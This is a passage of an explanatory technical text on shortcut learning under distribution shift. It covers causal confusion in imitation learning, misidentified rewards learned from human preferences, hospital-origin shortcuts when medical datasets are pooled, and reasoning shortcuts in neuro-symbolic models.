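De Haan and colleagues turn this into a method with two stages. If the model has n input variables, and any of them might influence the expert, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. In the first stage, they train a single network to learn a policy (a rule for choosing actions) for each set. For each training example, they pick a set at random, replace the variables outside it with zeros, and give the network the chosen set as an additional input.

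The second stage finds out which policy works. In one version, the system runs policies in the task and records each run's total reward. A linear regression then estimates how much each variable adds to the reward, and the system increasingly tries the sets of variables that look best. In the other version, the system collects the situations in which the policies disagree most and asks an expert what to do in them.

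Trying out policies revealed the true causes in MountainCar and Hopper within tens of attempts and recovered most of the lost performance. A rival method that matches the expert's overall behaviour needed about 1,500 attempts to do as well on Hopper. For the video games, a separate network first compressed each screen into 30 or 50 numbers. The method then scored as well in Pong and UpNDown as a model that used compressed screens without the previous action, and it also improved the results in Enduro. Asking the expert helped in MountainCar and Hopper but not in the video games, possibly because agreeing with an expert is an imperfect guide to scoring well.

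The method works best when each input variable stands for one thing. When De Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's variables together, the score fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with questions to an expert. The method also needs either an expert to ask or a safe place to try out bad policies, which is a serious restriction for a real car. They tested it only in simple simulated tasks.

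In some later methods, the human teacher indicates what matters during the demonstrations. In Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues' *CIVIL* (2025), a robot learns to pick up a coffee cup that always stands beside a bowl in the demonstrations. A robot trained with standard methods could learn to move to the spot beside the bowl, and then fail when the bowl is gone. With CIVIL, people attach physical markers to the relevant objects and describe the task in words, and the robot uses this information to filter what it sees. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of the human's gaze for a similar purpose.

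### Rewards learned from human preferences

The same fault can affect a model that judges behaviour. In preference-based reward learning, people compare two examples of behaviour and say which is better. A reward model learns to give each example a score r, so that the chance of a person preferring A to B is

exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Another system then learns to act in ways that score highly. Developers use this method for robots and chatbots, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The training again creates a distribution shift, because a system seeking high scores ends up behaving in ways unlike anything in the comparisons.

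In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this on three simulated robot tasks. They generated 52,326 comparisons from a known true reward, trained a reward model on them, then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success of robot trained on learned reward | Success of robot trained on true reward |
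|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned reward gave the worse robot a higher score in every task, so the robots had successfully maximised the wrong reward. In most of the feeding examples, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front. The reward model learned to give higher rewards for smaller values of the spoon's position relative to the mouth, including negative values, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

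In the reaching task, the inputs included the angles and speeds of the robot's joints, which were accurate but were not part of the true reward. The robot did worse the more of them Tien and colleagues left in. Removing them also slightly raised the reward model's accuracy on new comparisons, so they did not help even in distribution.

In more recent experiments with images, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, 2026) simulated a robot arm with a large and a small cube. The preferred behaviour was always to handle the larger cube. In training, that cube was always red in some tasks and always blue in others, and the researchers then swapped the colours. Accuracy fell from 83.3% to 16.7% for a model trained only on picking up cubes, and from 100% to 5.3% for one trained only on pulling them. Since guessing would give 50%,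 these models were mostly choosing the wrong cube because of its colour. The effect varied a lot between tasks, and a model trained only on pushing cubes still scored 61%.

Training on all four tasks together raised the swapped-colour score for picking up cubes to 53.3%, since no single colour was right in every task. When Hwang and colleagues also gave the model a reason for each preference ("the cube is larger") and trained it to base its scores on that reason, the score rose to 96%. A program generated the preferences and reasons, so the result does not show how well the method would work with vague or mistaken human explanations.

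*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a misleading cue, the phrase "Sure, here is the response:", to the start of 80% of preferred chatbot answers and 20% of rejected ones. Choosing the answer with the phrase, and guessing when both or neither had it, would be right 80% of the time. A standard reward model trained without the phrase judged only 70.6% of comparisons correctly on its usual test, so the phrase was probably a better guide in training than anything the model could learn from the content.

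For testing, the phrase appeared in 30% of both preferred and rejected answers, so it could not help tell them apart. On the original collection of conversations, the standard model's accuracy was 11.4 points lower than that of a model trained on unaltered data. On answers from other datasets, it was 5.8 points lower. Yang and colleagues call the first test in-distribution because the conversations come from the original collection, but the phrase's relationship to preference had changed in both tests. Their own model, which is designed to separate the causes of a preference from everything else, lost 1.7 and 1.1 points.

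Real cues are often harder to classify than a planted phrase. Reward models can favour long answers for their length, but longer answers may also contain more useful information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that part of the link between length and reward reflects real quality, and cites a finding that an ordinary reward model's scores level off beyond roughly 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). A model that ignored length might lose some information about quality.

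The people who give feedback can create misleading links too. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of medical experts who ask specialised questions and also prefer answers full of jargon. If the experts rate the answers to their own questions, a reward model may learn from their genuine preferences that jargon is good on those topics, even for readers who are not experts. The paper also explains that more of the same data may not help, because if two features of an answer always occur together, no number of comparisons can separate their effects. Like de Haan and colleagues, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend interventions, which here means varying one feature of the answers at a time.

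### Extra inputs that nobody added

In most of these cases, a developer could find the harmful variable in a list of inputs and delete it. But images can carry such variables in their pixels. In the chest X-rays, for example, most regions of a scan were enough to identify the hospital it came from.

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, studied 47 image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers. They trained simple classifiers to detect from these numbers how each picture had been taken and processed. For some encoders trained to match pictures with captions, the classifiers identified the level of JPEG compression, sharpening or resizing more than 80% of the time. Even with 95% of each photo masked, the classifiers for all the caption-trained encoders identified the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time,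 compared with 11% for guessing. Because of these traces, when a program classified a picture by finding similar ones, its accuracy depended on whether pictures of the same kind of object had undergone the same processing.

Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Invisible Shortcuts* that encoders pick up these traces because the traces help predict what the training pictures show. For example, photographers tend to use longer focal lengths for football than for plots of land, so a trace of the lens is a clue to the subject.

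To test this, they recompressed the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 classes. They assigned each class one of 22 JPEG settings and varied how often a picture received its class's setting instead of a random one. The stronger this link between class and setting, the better the networks did on test pictures with the same link. On the original test pictures, weak links had no noticeable effect, but strong ones lowered accuracy. The networks also became better at detecting resizing and the make of camera, although the researchers had changed only the compression.

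The links in ordinary training data are much weaker. Stojnić and colleagues measured the natural association between JPEG settings and classes in ImageNet at 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a network trained on the original pictures was only mildly sensitive to compression. The experiment with captioned photos from the web used real camera settings. The researchers chose three equally large sets of photos that differed in how strongly the settings were linked to the subject. The networks trained on the set with the strongest link were the most affected by camera differences and the worst at recognising objects.

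Reducing this sensitivity can improve accuracy after a shift. Blurring some training pictures, changing their colours and turning some grey raised a network's accuracy on sketches of the ImageNet classes from 26.4% to 30.0%. Some of that gain may simply come from training on grey pictures, which helps prepare a network for sketches. A more direct test added a small layer trained to hide the JPEG setting from a classifier while changing the encoder's output as little as possible. The layer improved many encoders' accuracy on sketches, artistic renditions and corrupted images, with the largest gains for the encoders that had been most sensitive. It sometimes lowered the accuracy of less sensitive encoders, such as DINOv2, which learns from pictures without labels or captions.

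## Can adding correctly labelled data create a shortcut?

When all the training X-rays come from one hospital, traces of that hospital in the images do not help a model diagnose disease, because healthy and diseased scans carry the same traces. If developers add scans from a second hospital with a different disease rate, the model can use traces of each hospital to predict disease, even if every label is correct.

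Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 10,000 scans, and 20% of A's scans and 2% of B's show a disease. Within either hospital's data, a scan's origin doesn't help predict the disease, because every scan has the same origin. In the pooled data, A supplies 2,000 of the 2,200 diseased scans (91%) but only 45% of the healthy ones, so origin predicts the label.

Suppose a faint shadow on a scan is ten times as common in diseased patients as in healthy ones at both hospitals. The probability of disease that a model should assign to a scan with this shadow depends on the disease rate in the training data.

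| Training data | Probability of disease, scan from A | Probability of disease, scan from B |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 71% | 71% |
| B only | 17% | 17% |
| Both, and the model uses the hospital | 71% | 17% |
| Both, and the model ignores the hospital | 55% | 55% |

If the model classifies a scan as diseased whenever the probability of disease is above 50%, training only on hospital A makes it flag scans with this shadow at both hospitals. After training on both hospitals, a model that uses the hospital as a feature stops flagging them at B. This improves average accuracy, since 83% of B's patients with the shadow are healthy, but the model now misses every diseased patient at B whose only sign is the shadow. If B's disease rate later rose to 20%, the model would still give these patients a 17% probability of disease, when the correct probability would be 71%.

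### Four collections of chest X-rays

In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked for this effect in real scans. They used four public collections, each with at least 100,000 scans, from Boston, Stanford, the NIH and a hospital in Spain. The nine labels were seven conditions, such as pneumonia, plus "any of these" and "no finding".

For each label, they compared a network trained on one hospital's scans with a network trained on those scans plus a second hospital's. They tested both networks on the same new scans from both hospitals. Four choices of first hospital, three of second hospital and nine labels gave 108 comparisons. They scored each network by its worst-group accuracy across four groups: the diseased and healthy scans from each hospital.

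Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons, or 43%. This is surprising because the test data included scans from the second hospital, so adding it made the training data more like the test data. When Compton and colleagues randomly cut the pooled scans to the size of the first hospital's collection, the share rose to 51%. Some of the benefit of adding a second hospital therefore came from having more scans.

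For most conditions, the results were worse when the added hospital had a lower disease rate than the original one. The same is true in the example above, where adding B to A harms B's diseased patients but adding A to B does not. Adding the NIH scans, which had the lowest pneumonia rate (1.3%, against 6.8% in Boston), lowered worst-group accuracy in 59% of comparisons, compared with 33% for the Boston scans.

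Pooling two hospitals raised the score in the earlier pneumonia study, but that was an overall score, not worst-group accuracy.

### Did the networks use the hospital?

To find out, Compton and colleagues divided the test scans into two groups. The "shortcut group" contains the scans that a rule based only on the hospital would classify correctly, which in the example are hospital A's diseased scans and hospital B's healthy ones. The "leftover group" contains A's healthy scans and B's diseased ones. A network that uses the hospital should improve on the shortcut group and get worse on the leftover group, whereas a network that learns more about the disease should not get worse on either. In 37 of the 47 comparisons where worst-group accuracy fell, the network improved on the shortcut group and got worse on the leftover group.

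The lower worst-group accuracy could also result from a lower overall disease rate. Adding a hospital with little disease lowers that rate, so even a network that ignores the hospital will classify fewer scans as diseased, as in the last row of the table. This would lower accuracy on diseased scans and raise it on healthy ones at both hospitals, but it would not obviously favour the shortcut group over the leftover group. The 37 cases are therefore better evidence of a shortcut than the fall in worst-group accuracy alone.

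Compton and colleagues also found that the worst-scoring group was part of the leftover group in 44 of the 47 cases. This is weaker evidence, because the same was true in 48 of the 61 comparisons where worst-group accuracy did not fall.

A simple classifier could identify the hospital almost perfectly from the networks' internal representations, even for hospitals that were not in the training data, but it could identify the disease only 70–80% of the time. A network that saw only the central 8 by 8 pixels of a scan could tell the Boston and Stanford scans from the NIH and Spanish ones 99.6% of the time. However, a network can carry information about the hospital without relying on it. Compton and colleagues cite an earlier finding that even an untrained network's representations cluster by scanner type.

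*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examines ten large models for tissue images and traces mistakes in classifying cancer type to images of other classes from the same medical centre.

### Why pneumonia suffered and cardiomegaly gained

The rates of both pneumonia and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) varied widely between hospitals. Yet adding data from another hospital almost always improved worst-group accuracy for cardiomegaly, while for pneumonia it rarely helped and often caused large declines.

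Compton and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because some conditions are harder to see than others. The median worst-group accuracy was 36% for cardiomegaly and 16% for pneumonia. A hospital's disease rate can decide the answer when the evidence in a scan is weak, but it hardly matters when the evidence is clear. If the shadow in the example were 1,000 times as common in patients with the disease as in patients without it, the probability of disease would be 95% even at hospital B.

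Compton and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they mention that the hospitals may also have labelled scans differently. For most of these scans, a program extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, show a Boston scan that has a pneumonia label even though its report found nothing "to suggest pneumonia". Two radiologists checked some of the Boston and Stanford labels for them and disagreed with a substantial number. Wrong labels may therefore have caused some of the harm in Compton and colleagues' experiments, although the worked example shows that pooling can create the correlation even when every label is correct.

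### Balancing the disease rates

Compton and colleagues then tried to remove the correlation by discarding scans without the condition from the hospital with the lower rate until the rates matched. This can discard much of the data. In the example, B has 200 scans with the condition, so it could keep only 800 of its 9,800 scans without it.

Balancing improved on the unbalanced pool in 45 of the 47 comparisons where adding a hospital had done harm, but the balanced pool beat the single hospital in only 33. Balancing lowered worst-group accuracy in 26 of the 61 other comparisons, probably because it threw away data. Overall, the number of comparisons in which two hospitals did worse than one fell from 47 to 21.

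Compton and colleagues also compared balanced and unbalanced pools of equal size to separate the effect of balancing from the loss of data. Balancing did harm in 16% of these comparisons, down from about a quarter in the earlier ones. But discarding healthy scans also raises the overall disease rate, so the success of balancing does not prove that the hospital shortcut caused all the original damage.

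Balancing failed most often for atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung. Compton and colleagues point to a theoretical result that balancing can fail when the scan does not fully identify the hospital. Suppose that half the patients at each of two hospitals are ill, and that illness always produces a haze on the scan. At one hospital, an old machine also produces the haze in half of the healthy patients. The hospital alone no longer predicts illness, but a hazy scan means a two-thirds chance of illness at the hospital with the old machine and certain illness at the other. A model that cannot tell the hospitals apart has to assign the same probability at both. The atelectasis networks carried less information about the hospital than the others (a classifier identified it 93% of the time, against 99%). This fits the explanation but is only weak evidence for it.

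### Choosing which hospitals to add

In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) consider a hospital that has already used all its own data and wants better predictions for its patients. They used records from 12 American hospitals, with 1,500 training patients from each, to predict which intensive-care patients would die. Adding one hospital's records to the training data raised the AUC by 0.08 at a second hospital but lowered it by 0.01 at a third.

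They describe this as a trade-off. Adding patients reduces the error from a small sample, but patients from elsewhere can make the training data less like the target population. In a simplified version of their model, if the existing data are at a distance of 0.1 from the target population and an equally large new source is at 0.5, the combined data are at 0.3. A greater distance raises the theoretical upper limit on the error, though not necessarily the error itself.

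They advise adding the most similar hospitals first. To measure similarity, they train a simple classifier to tell two hospitals' patients apart, and the harder this is, the more similar the hospitals are. This score had a modest correlation (−0.30) with the change in AUC when a model trained at one hospital was used at another. Differences in patients' age, sex and race, and in death rates, did not correlate significantly with that change.

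For one hospital, the AUC was 0.842 with its own data. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised it to 0.855, adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826, and adding a mixture from all the hospitals left it unchanged. But adding data from the three most similar hospitals lowered accuracy for this hospital's worst-off patient group from 75% to 50%, while at another hospital the same strategy raised it from 58% to 83%. Shen and colleagues suspect small samples explain these swings in accuracy.

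Two of the same researchers later tested the advice on racial groups. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026) found that the similarity score did not predict whether a new source would improve accuracy for a particular group, and neither did the number or share of patients from that group in the new source. Yet on average, the best available source raised accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 points, while the worst lowered it by 4.1.

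The change did correlate with whether the new data brought the share of patients the model flagged closer to the share who had the outcome. Part of this correlation is automatic, because the gap between the two shares can never exceed the model's error rate. Measuring the gap also requires labelled patients from the target hospital, and those labels could be used to measure accuracy directly.

### Later tests of pooling

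Adding outside data with a very high disease rate made a mammography classifier worse. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on exams from a screening programme in Newfoundland and Labrador and got an AUC of 0.737. They then added only abnormal cases from two outside collections. The AUC on new Newfoundland exams fell to between 0.620 and 0.644, and was lower with both collections than with either one alone.

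This AUC compares Newfoundland exams only with each other, so a general tendency to flag more or fewer of them cannot explain the fall. The classifier may have learned to rank exams by how much they resembled the outside scans. But each training step used a fixed number of abnormal scans, so the outside cases displaced some of the few local ones, which could have lowered the AUC without any shortcut.

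Other medical studies found that pooling often helps, at least on average. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* (Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues, 2026) combined data from Swiss and American intensive-care units. Pooled training was among the best strategies when the target hospital had either little data or a lot. With a moderate amount, methods that explicitly align the two sources did better. The study used overall scores, so it does not rule out harm to particular groups.

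In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) predicted deaths at seven Toronto hospitals. Training on data from all seven raised the AUC by an average of 0.04 for both academic and community hospitals. But further training on growing amounts of community-hospital data steadily worsened predictions at the academic hospitals, and predictions for one hospital were best when the training data excluded another hospital.

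Pooling also seems less risky when knowing the source of the data helps little with the task. In *Automatic segmentation of spinal cord lesions in MS*, a model has to outline lesions on a scan, and knowing which hospital the scan came from would hardly help it locate them. Adding data from a second site did not degrade the model's performance.

The same correlation can arise outside medicine. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied robots that learn from many separately recorded sets of demonstrations. Suppose that two sets have no camera viewpoints or tasks in common, and that viewpoint and task are independent within each set. In the pool, the strength of the link between them, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

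4/(C + 4),

where C measures the variety of viewpoints and tasks within the two sets, in bits. If each set has one viewpoint and one task, C is 0 and the viewpoint predicts the task perfectly. If each has four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks, C is 8 and the link falls to 1/3.

In a test with a real robot arm, each set of demonstrations paired one viewpoint with one object and instruction. With the pairings swapped, the robot succeeded only 20% of the time and often did the task paired with the viewpoint instead of the one in the instruction. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, raised its success rate to 75%. More variety did not always help. In a simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, and success on new combinations fell to zero.

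## Can a correct rule teach a model the wrong concepts?

Developers can also give a model a rule that its answers must obey, such as "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". A self-driving car's input is a camera image, so a neural network, called the concept extractor, first turns the image into concepts such as "pedestrian" and "red light". The fixed rule then turns these concepts into a label such as "stop". Researchers call this combination a neuro-symbolic predictor.

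People usually label each training image only with whether the car should stop, not with what the image contains, because labelling every concept is expensive. If the network classifies pedestrians as red lights, the rule still gives the right answer, so training doesn't correct the mistake. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, call this a reasoning shortcut, in which the model follows the rule and predicts the right labels but gives the rule's concepts the wrong meaning.

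### 27 ways to obey one rule

Suppose that every image shows a clear road, a red light, a pedestrian, or both a red light and a pedestrian, and that the car should go only if the road is clear. The network has to predict a clear road correctly, because any other prediction would make the car stop. For each of the other three states, it can predict any of the three, because they all make the car stop. If the network is flexible enough to learn any mapping from true states to predicted states, 27 mappings give perfect labels, and only one of them is intended. More images would not narrow the choice, since all 27 give the right label in every possible state.

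The differences matter once the rule changes. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of reusing the network in an autonomous ambulance, which may ignore red lights in an emergency. The ambulance's second rule is "in an emergency, go if there is no pedestrian", and otherwise it stops.

| True state | Reports that give the right action in ordinary driving | Those that also give the right action in an emergency |
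|---|---|---|
| Clear road | Clear road | Clear road |
| Red light only | Red light, pedestrian, or both | Red light |
| Pedestrian only | Red light, pedestrian, or both | Pedestrian, or both |
| Both | Red light, pedestrian, or both | Pedestrian, or both |
| Number of patterns | 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 |

Only 4 of the 27 patterns always produce the right action in an emergency. The ambulance stops for every pedestrian only if the network predicts a pedestrian in both of the last two states, which happens in 1 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 patterns. In the other 15, the ambulance drives on in at least one state where a pedestrian is present. Of the 12 safe patterns, 8 make it stop needlessly at a red light when nobody is crossing. These counts are not probabilities, because training may favour some patterns over others.

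### Why training cannot tell the patterns apart

DeepProbLog, a widely studied neuro-symbolic predictor, assigns a probability to each combination of concepts c and adds up the probabilities of those that lead to a label y:

p(y | x) = Σ_c p(c | x) · 1[the rule turns c into y],

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the network looks at a pedestrian and assigns 70% to "pedestrian only", 20% to "red light only", 5% to "both" and 5% to "clear road". The probability of "stop" is 95%. If the network swapped the first two figures, it would still be 95%, and the training loss, −log 0.95, would not change either.

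In general, let g be the true concepts, β the rule, and α the map from the true concepts to the ones the network reports. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues count the maps that satisfy

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

The intended map, α(g) = g, always satisfies this condition. Any other map that satisfies it is a reasoning shortcut. Reasoning shortcuts are unintended optima of the training objective, so neither better optimisation nor more examples of the same kind can remove them.

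When the training data cover every combination of concepts and the network can learn any map, the total has a simple formula. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, show that it is

Π_y |S_y|^|S_y|,

where |S_y| is the number of concept combinations that the rule assigns to label y. In the driving example, one combination means "go" and three mean "stop", so the total is 1¹ × 3³ = 27. If the label says whether three bits (each 0 or 1) contain an odd number of ones, four combinations lead to each label, and the total is 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536.

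A network can also mix maps, for instance by giving "pedestrian" and "red light" a probability of 50% each. In DeepProbLog and similar systems, if each image determines its concepts and each set of concepts determines its label, ruling out every unmixed shortcut also rules out the mixed ones. A model that fits the labels perfectly must then have the right concepts.

Four conditions control how many maps survive:

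- The knowledge. With two yes-or-no concepts, the rule y = 2c₁ + c₂ gives each of the four combinations its own label and leaves no room for shortcuts. The rule "c₁ or c₂" gives three combinations the same label.
- The training data. Suppose that a model learns to add handwritten digits from two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct reading.
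- The objective. If training also requires the model to redraw the image from its concepts, reading two different digits as the same one becomes costly.
- The maps that the network can learn. A network that sees both digits at once can report them in the wrong order without changing the sum, whereas a network that reads each digit separately cannot.

Reading digits separately with the same network can also guarantee, for finite data, that a low label error implies a low concept error. If the network often mistakes 4 for 7, it will sometimes misread every digit in a row of 4s and get the sum wrong. The upper bound on the concept error is proportional to the label error raised to the power 1/k, where k is the number of digits added. With two digits, cutting the label error to a hundredth cuts this bound only to a tenth. The argument works for sums because 4 + 4 and 7 + 7 differ. It fails if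 the label records whether two bits differ, since a pair of zeros and a pair of ones have the same label.

### Experiments with digits

The rule of addition is correct in the strictest sense discussed earlier, because it holds everywhere, but it does not guarantee that a model learns the correct concepts. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues tested three neuro-symbolic systems on the sum of two handwritten digits, with every pair of digits in the training data. DeepProbLog enforces the rule strictly, the Semantic Loss penalises a network for breaking it, and Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth. Depending on the system, 83% to 100% of the runs that fitted the labels almost perfectly had learned a reasoning shortcut. No such run learned one when the systems processed the two digits separately.

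Processing the digits separately was not enough for the systems to learn them correctly when the training data contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd digits. The systems were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a model finds more of the true cases with fewer false alarms. The three systems scored between 85.1 and 99.3 on the sums but between 0.1 and 0.3 on the digits, so they were adding almost entirely wrong digits.

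Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, tested DeepProbLog after a shift in the data. The model first learned from four kinds of sum: 0 + 6, 4 + 6, 2 + 8 and 4 + 8. A network that reads 0 as 1, 2 as 3, both 4 and 6 as 5, and 8 as 7 gets all four right. Six readings of these digits give the right sums. The model then learned from sums of odd digits. On new combinations, such as an even digit plus an odd one, its accuracy was about 10%.

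In another task, the model classified two objects as having the same colour, the same shape, both or neither. Its accuracy on new combinations was about 25%, the same as guessing if the four answers were equally common.

These experiments show that a model can have a correct rule and still fail out of distribution. None of them includes a model without the rule, so they don't show whether the rule caused the failure.

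### Do models do better without the rule?

Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues compared models with and without the rule on a sequence of nine addition tasks designed to have no reasoning shortcuts. The model with the rule, DeepProbLog, received no concept labels. The model without it was a concept bottleneck model, which also extracts concepts but learns how to turn them into task labels. It received concept labels for 10% of the examples. When trained on all the tasks at once, both models got about 96% of the task labels right.

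When the models learned the tasks one after another, both tended to forget earlier ones. When both replayed old examples in the same way, the model with the rule got 68.3% of labels right across all tasks, and the model without it got 18.6%. Without replay, the rule did not help; accuracy was 6.9% with it and 11.7% without it. The large benefit with replay makes sense because a fixed rule cannot be forgotten.

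The closest test of the driving example is in Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*. The researchers trained models on computer-generated street scenes, then tested them under an emergency rule for ambulances. One of the models without a rule used CLIP, which was pretrained on a large collection of images and captions. The table gives F1 scores, with standard deviations for the emergency test.

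| Model | Has the rule? | Labels, ordinary driving | Concepts | Labels, emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | Yes | 80 | 49 | 62 ± 9 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | Yes | 82 | 46 | 72 ± 6 |
| Ordinary network | No | 93 | 44 | 47 ± 19 |
| Network using CLIP | No | 90 | 43 | 81 ± 6 |
| Concept bottleneck model | No | 60 | 61 | 45 ± 5 |

The two models with the rule did worse than the ordinary network in ordinary driving and better in the emergency test. This is the opposite of what we would see if the rule raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy. But the ordinary network's larger drop may be partly because it has no rule to replace, whereas developers can give a neuro-symbolic model the emergency rule in place of the original one. The network using CLIP did best in the emergency test, so pretraining may matter more here than having the rule.

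Systems without the rule did not clearly learn better concepts either. On sums of even or odd digits, Bortolotti and colleagues measured concept scores of 6 and 5 for the two systems with the rule, 7 for an ordinary network and 4 for one using CLIP. The concept bottleneck model scored 44, but it had received some concept labels. The scores for the ordinary and CLIP networks are rough because the researchers had to infer the concepts from the networks' internal activity, using a method that can underestimate concept quality.

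A third comparison uses real street scenes. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues report that DeepProbLog, which uses the rule, scored 71.4 on driving actions and 39.4 on concepts when trained without concept labels. With concept labels, it scored 68.2 and 60.5. A model trained with concept labels but without the rule scored 70.8 and 62.1, so the rule made little difference when both models had the labels. This experiment had no OOD test.

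There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that removing the rule would help. A model that learns both the concepts and the rule can get either wrong. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues give the example of predicting whether the sum of two digits is odd, from training data in which an even digit never comes before an odd one. With the correct rule, a network that swaps odd and even still gives the right answer for the missing pairs. A learned rule that scores odd digits as 1 and even digits as 0, then subtracts the second score from the first, also fits all the training data, but it gives −1 instead of 1 for an even digit followed by an odd one.

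The available comparisons therefore do not show that a correct rule makes a model worse than it would be with no rule. The danger comes from trusting the names of the concepts. An engineer who adds the emergency rule assumes that the model's "pedestrian" concept detects pedestrians. If that assumption is wrong, the car's explanation for stopping could be a red light when it had detected a person, or a formal safety check could approve a car that cannot recognise pedestrians.

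### Ways to rule out reasoning shortcuts

Each of the main remedies would remove some of the 27 patterns in the driving example.

| Remedy | Patterns left | Always right in an emergency | Would drive on with a pedestrian present |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 4 | 15 |
| Redrawing the image from the concepts | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Concept labels for "pedestrian only" | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Concept labels for "pedestrian only" and "red light only" | 3 | 2 | 1 |
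| The same concept labels, plus redrawing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Training on the emergency rule too | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Detecting pedestrians and lights separately | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Removing patterns can increase the share that are dangerous. Having the model redraw the image, which researchers call reconstruction, removes every pattern that merges two different states. But 4 of the remaining 6 patterns (67%) are dangerous, compared with 15 of the original 27 (56%). Real street scenes are also difficult to redraw, and the model needs an additional network to do it.

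Separate detection works perfectly here if the part of the network that reports pedestrians gets no information about traffic lights, and vice versa. In practice, either a person has to mark where each object is, or a detector has to find the objects and may make mistakes. Handwritten digits are much easier to separate.

Another remedy, entropy maximisation, encourages the model to use every combination of concepts about equally often. If the four states were equally common, this would favour the same six patterns as redrawing. It adds little computation and needs no extra labels, but it does not guarantee fewer shortcuts, and it can push the model away from the right concepts when some combinations are rare.

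Marconato, Vergari and colleagues tested several remedies on the sums of even or odd digits. All the models already processed each digit separately. The table shows F1 scores for recognising the digits.

| Added remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
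| Reconstruction and concept labels | 1.9 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy and concept labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

No single remedy was enough, and the best combination depended on the system. The Semantic Loss may have benefited less because it predicts the label with a separate network layer, which gives it more freedom. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) also find that how a system connects its rules to its network is critical. Their design puts rules and constraints into a single matrix.

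Training on several tasks can work very well if the tasks complement one another. In an experiment with only three pairs of digits, models that learned to add scored 0.0 on recognising the digits, while models that learned both to add and to multiply scored between 98.3 and 99.8. But every task needs its own labels, and it may not be obvious which tasks to combine. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues say that learning both operations from the pairs 4, 5 and 3, 2 would rule out all shortcuts. However, a model could still read 4 as 5 and 5 as 4, because the sum and product of two digits determine which digits they are but not their order. A further example, such as 4 paired with 3, would be needed to prevent this.

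Concept labels are the most direct remedy, but ruling out every shortcut may require labeling every combination of concepts, and the number of combinations doubles with each new yes-or-no concept. Large pretrained models could supply labels with less human effort, but they make mistakes about even basic visual concepts. On the real street scenes, concept labels raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 60.5 but lowered its driving-action score from 71.4 to 68.2. Using entropy instead raised the concept score to 48.1 and the driving-action score to 72.1.

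A few concept labels can sometimes improve OOD accuracy a lot. In the tests with new combinations of digits and objects, Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues used concept labels and also had the model rehearse the concepts it had learned in earlier tasks. This raised OOD accuracy by about 40 points for digits and 60 for objects compared with rehearsing the earlier labels. Labelling the concepts in 1% of the training examples, or about 30 examples per digit task and 12 per object task, was enough for a large improvement.

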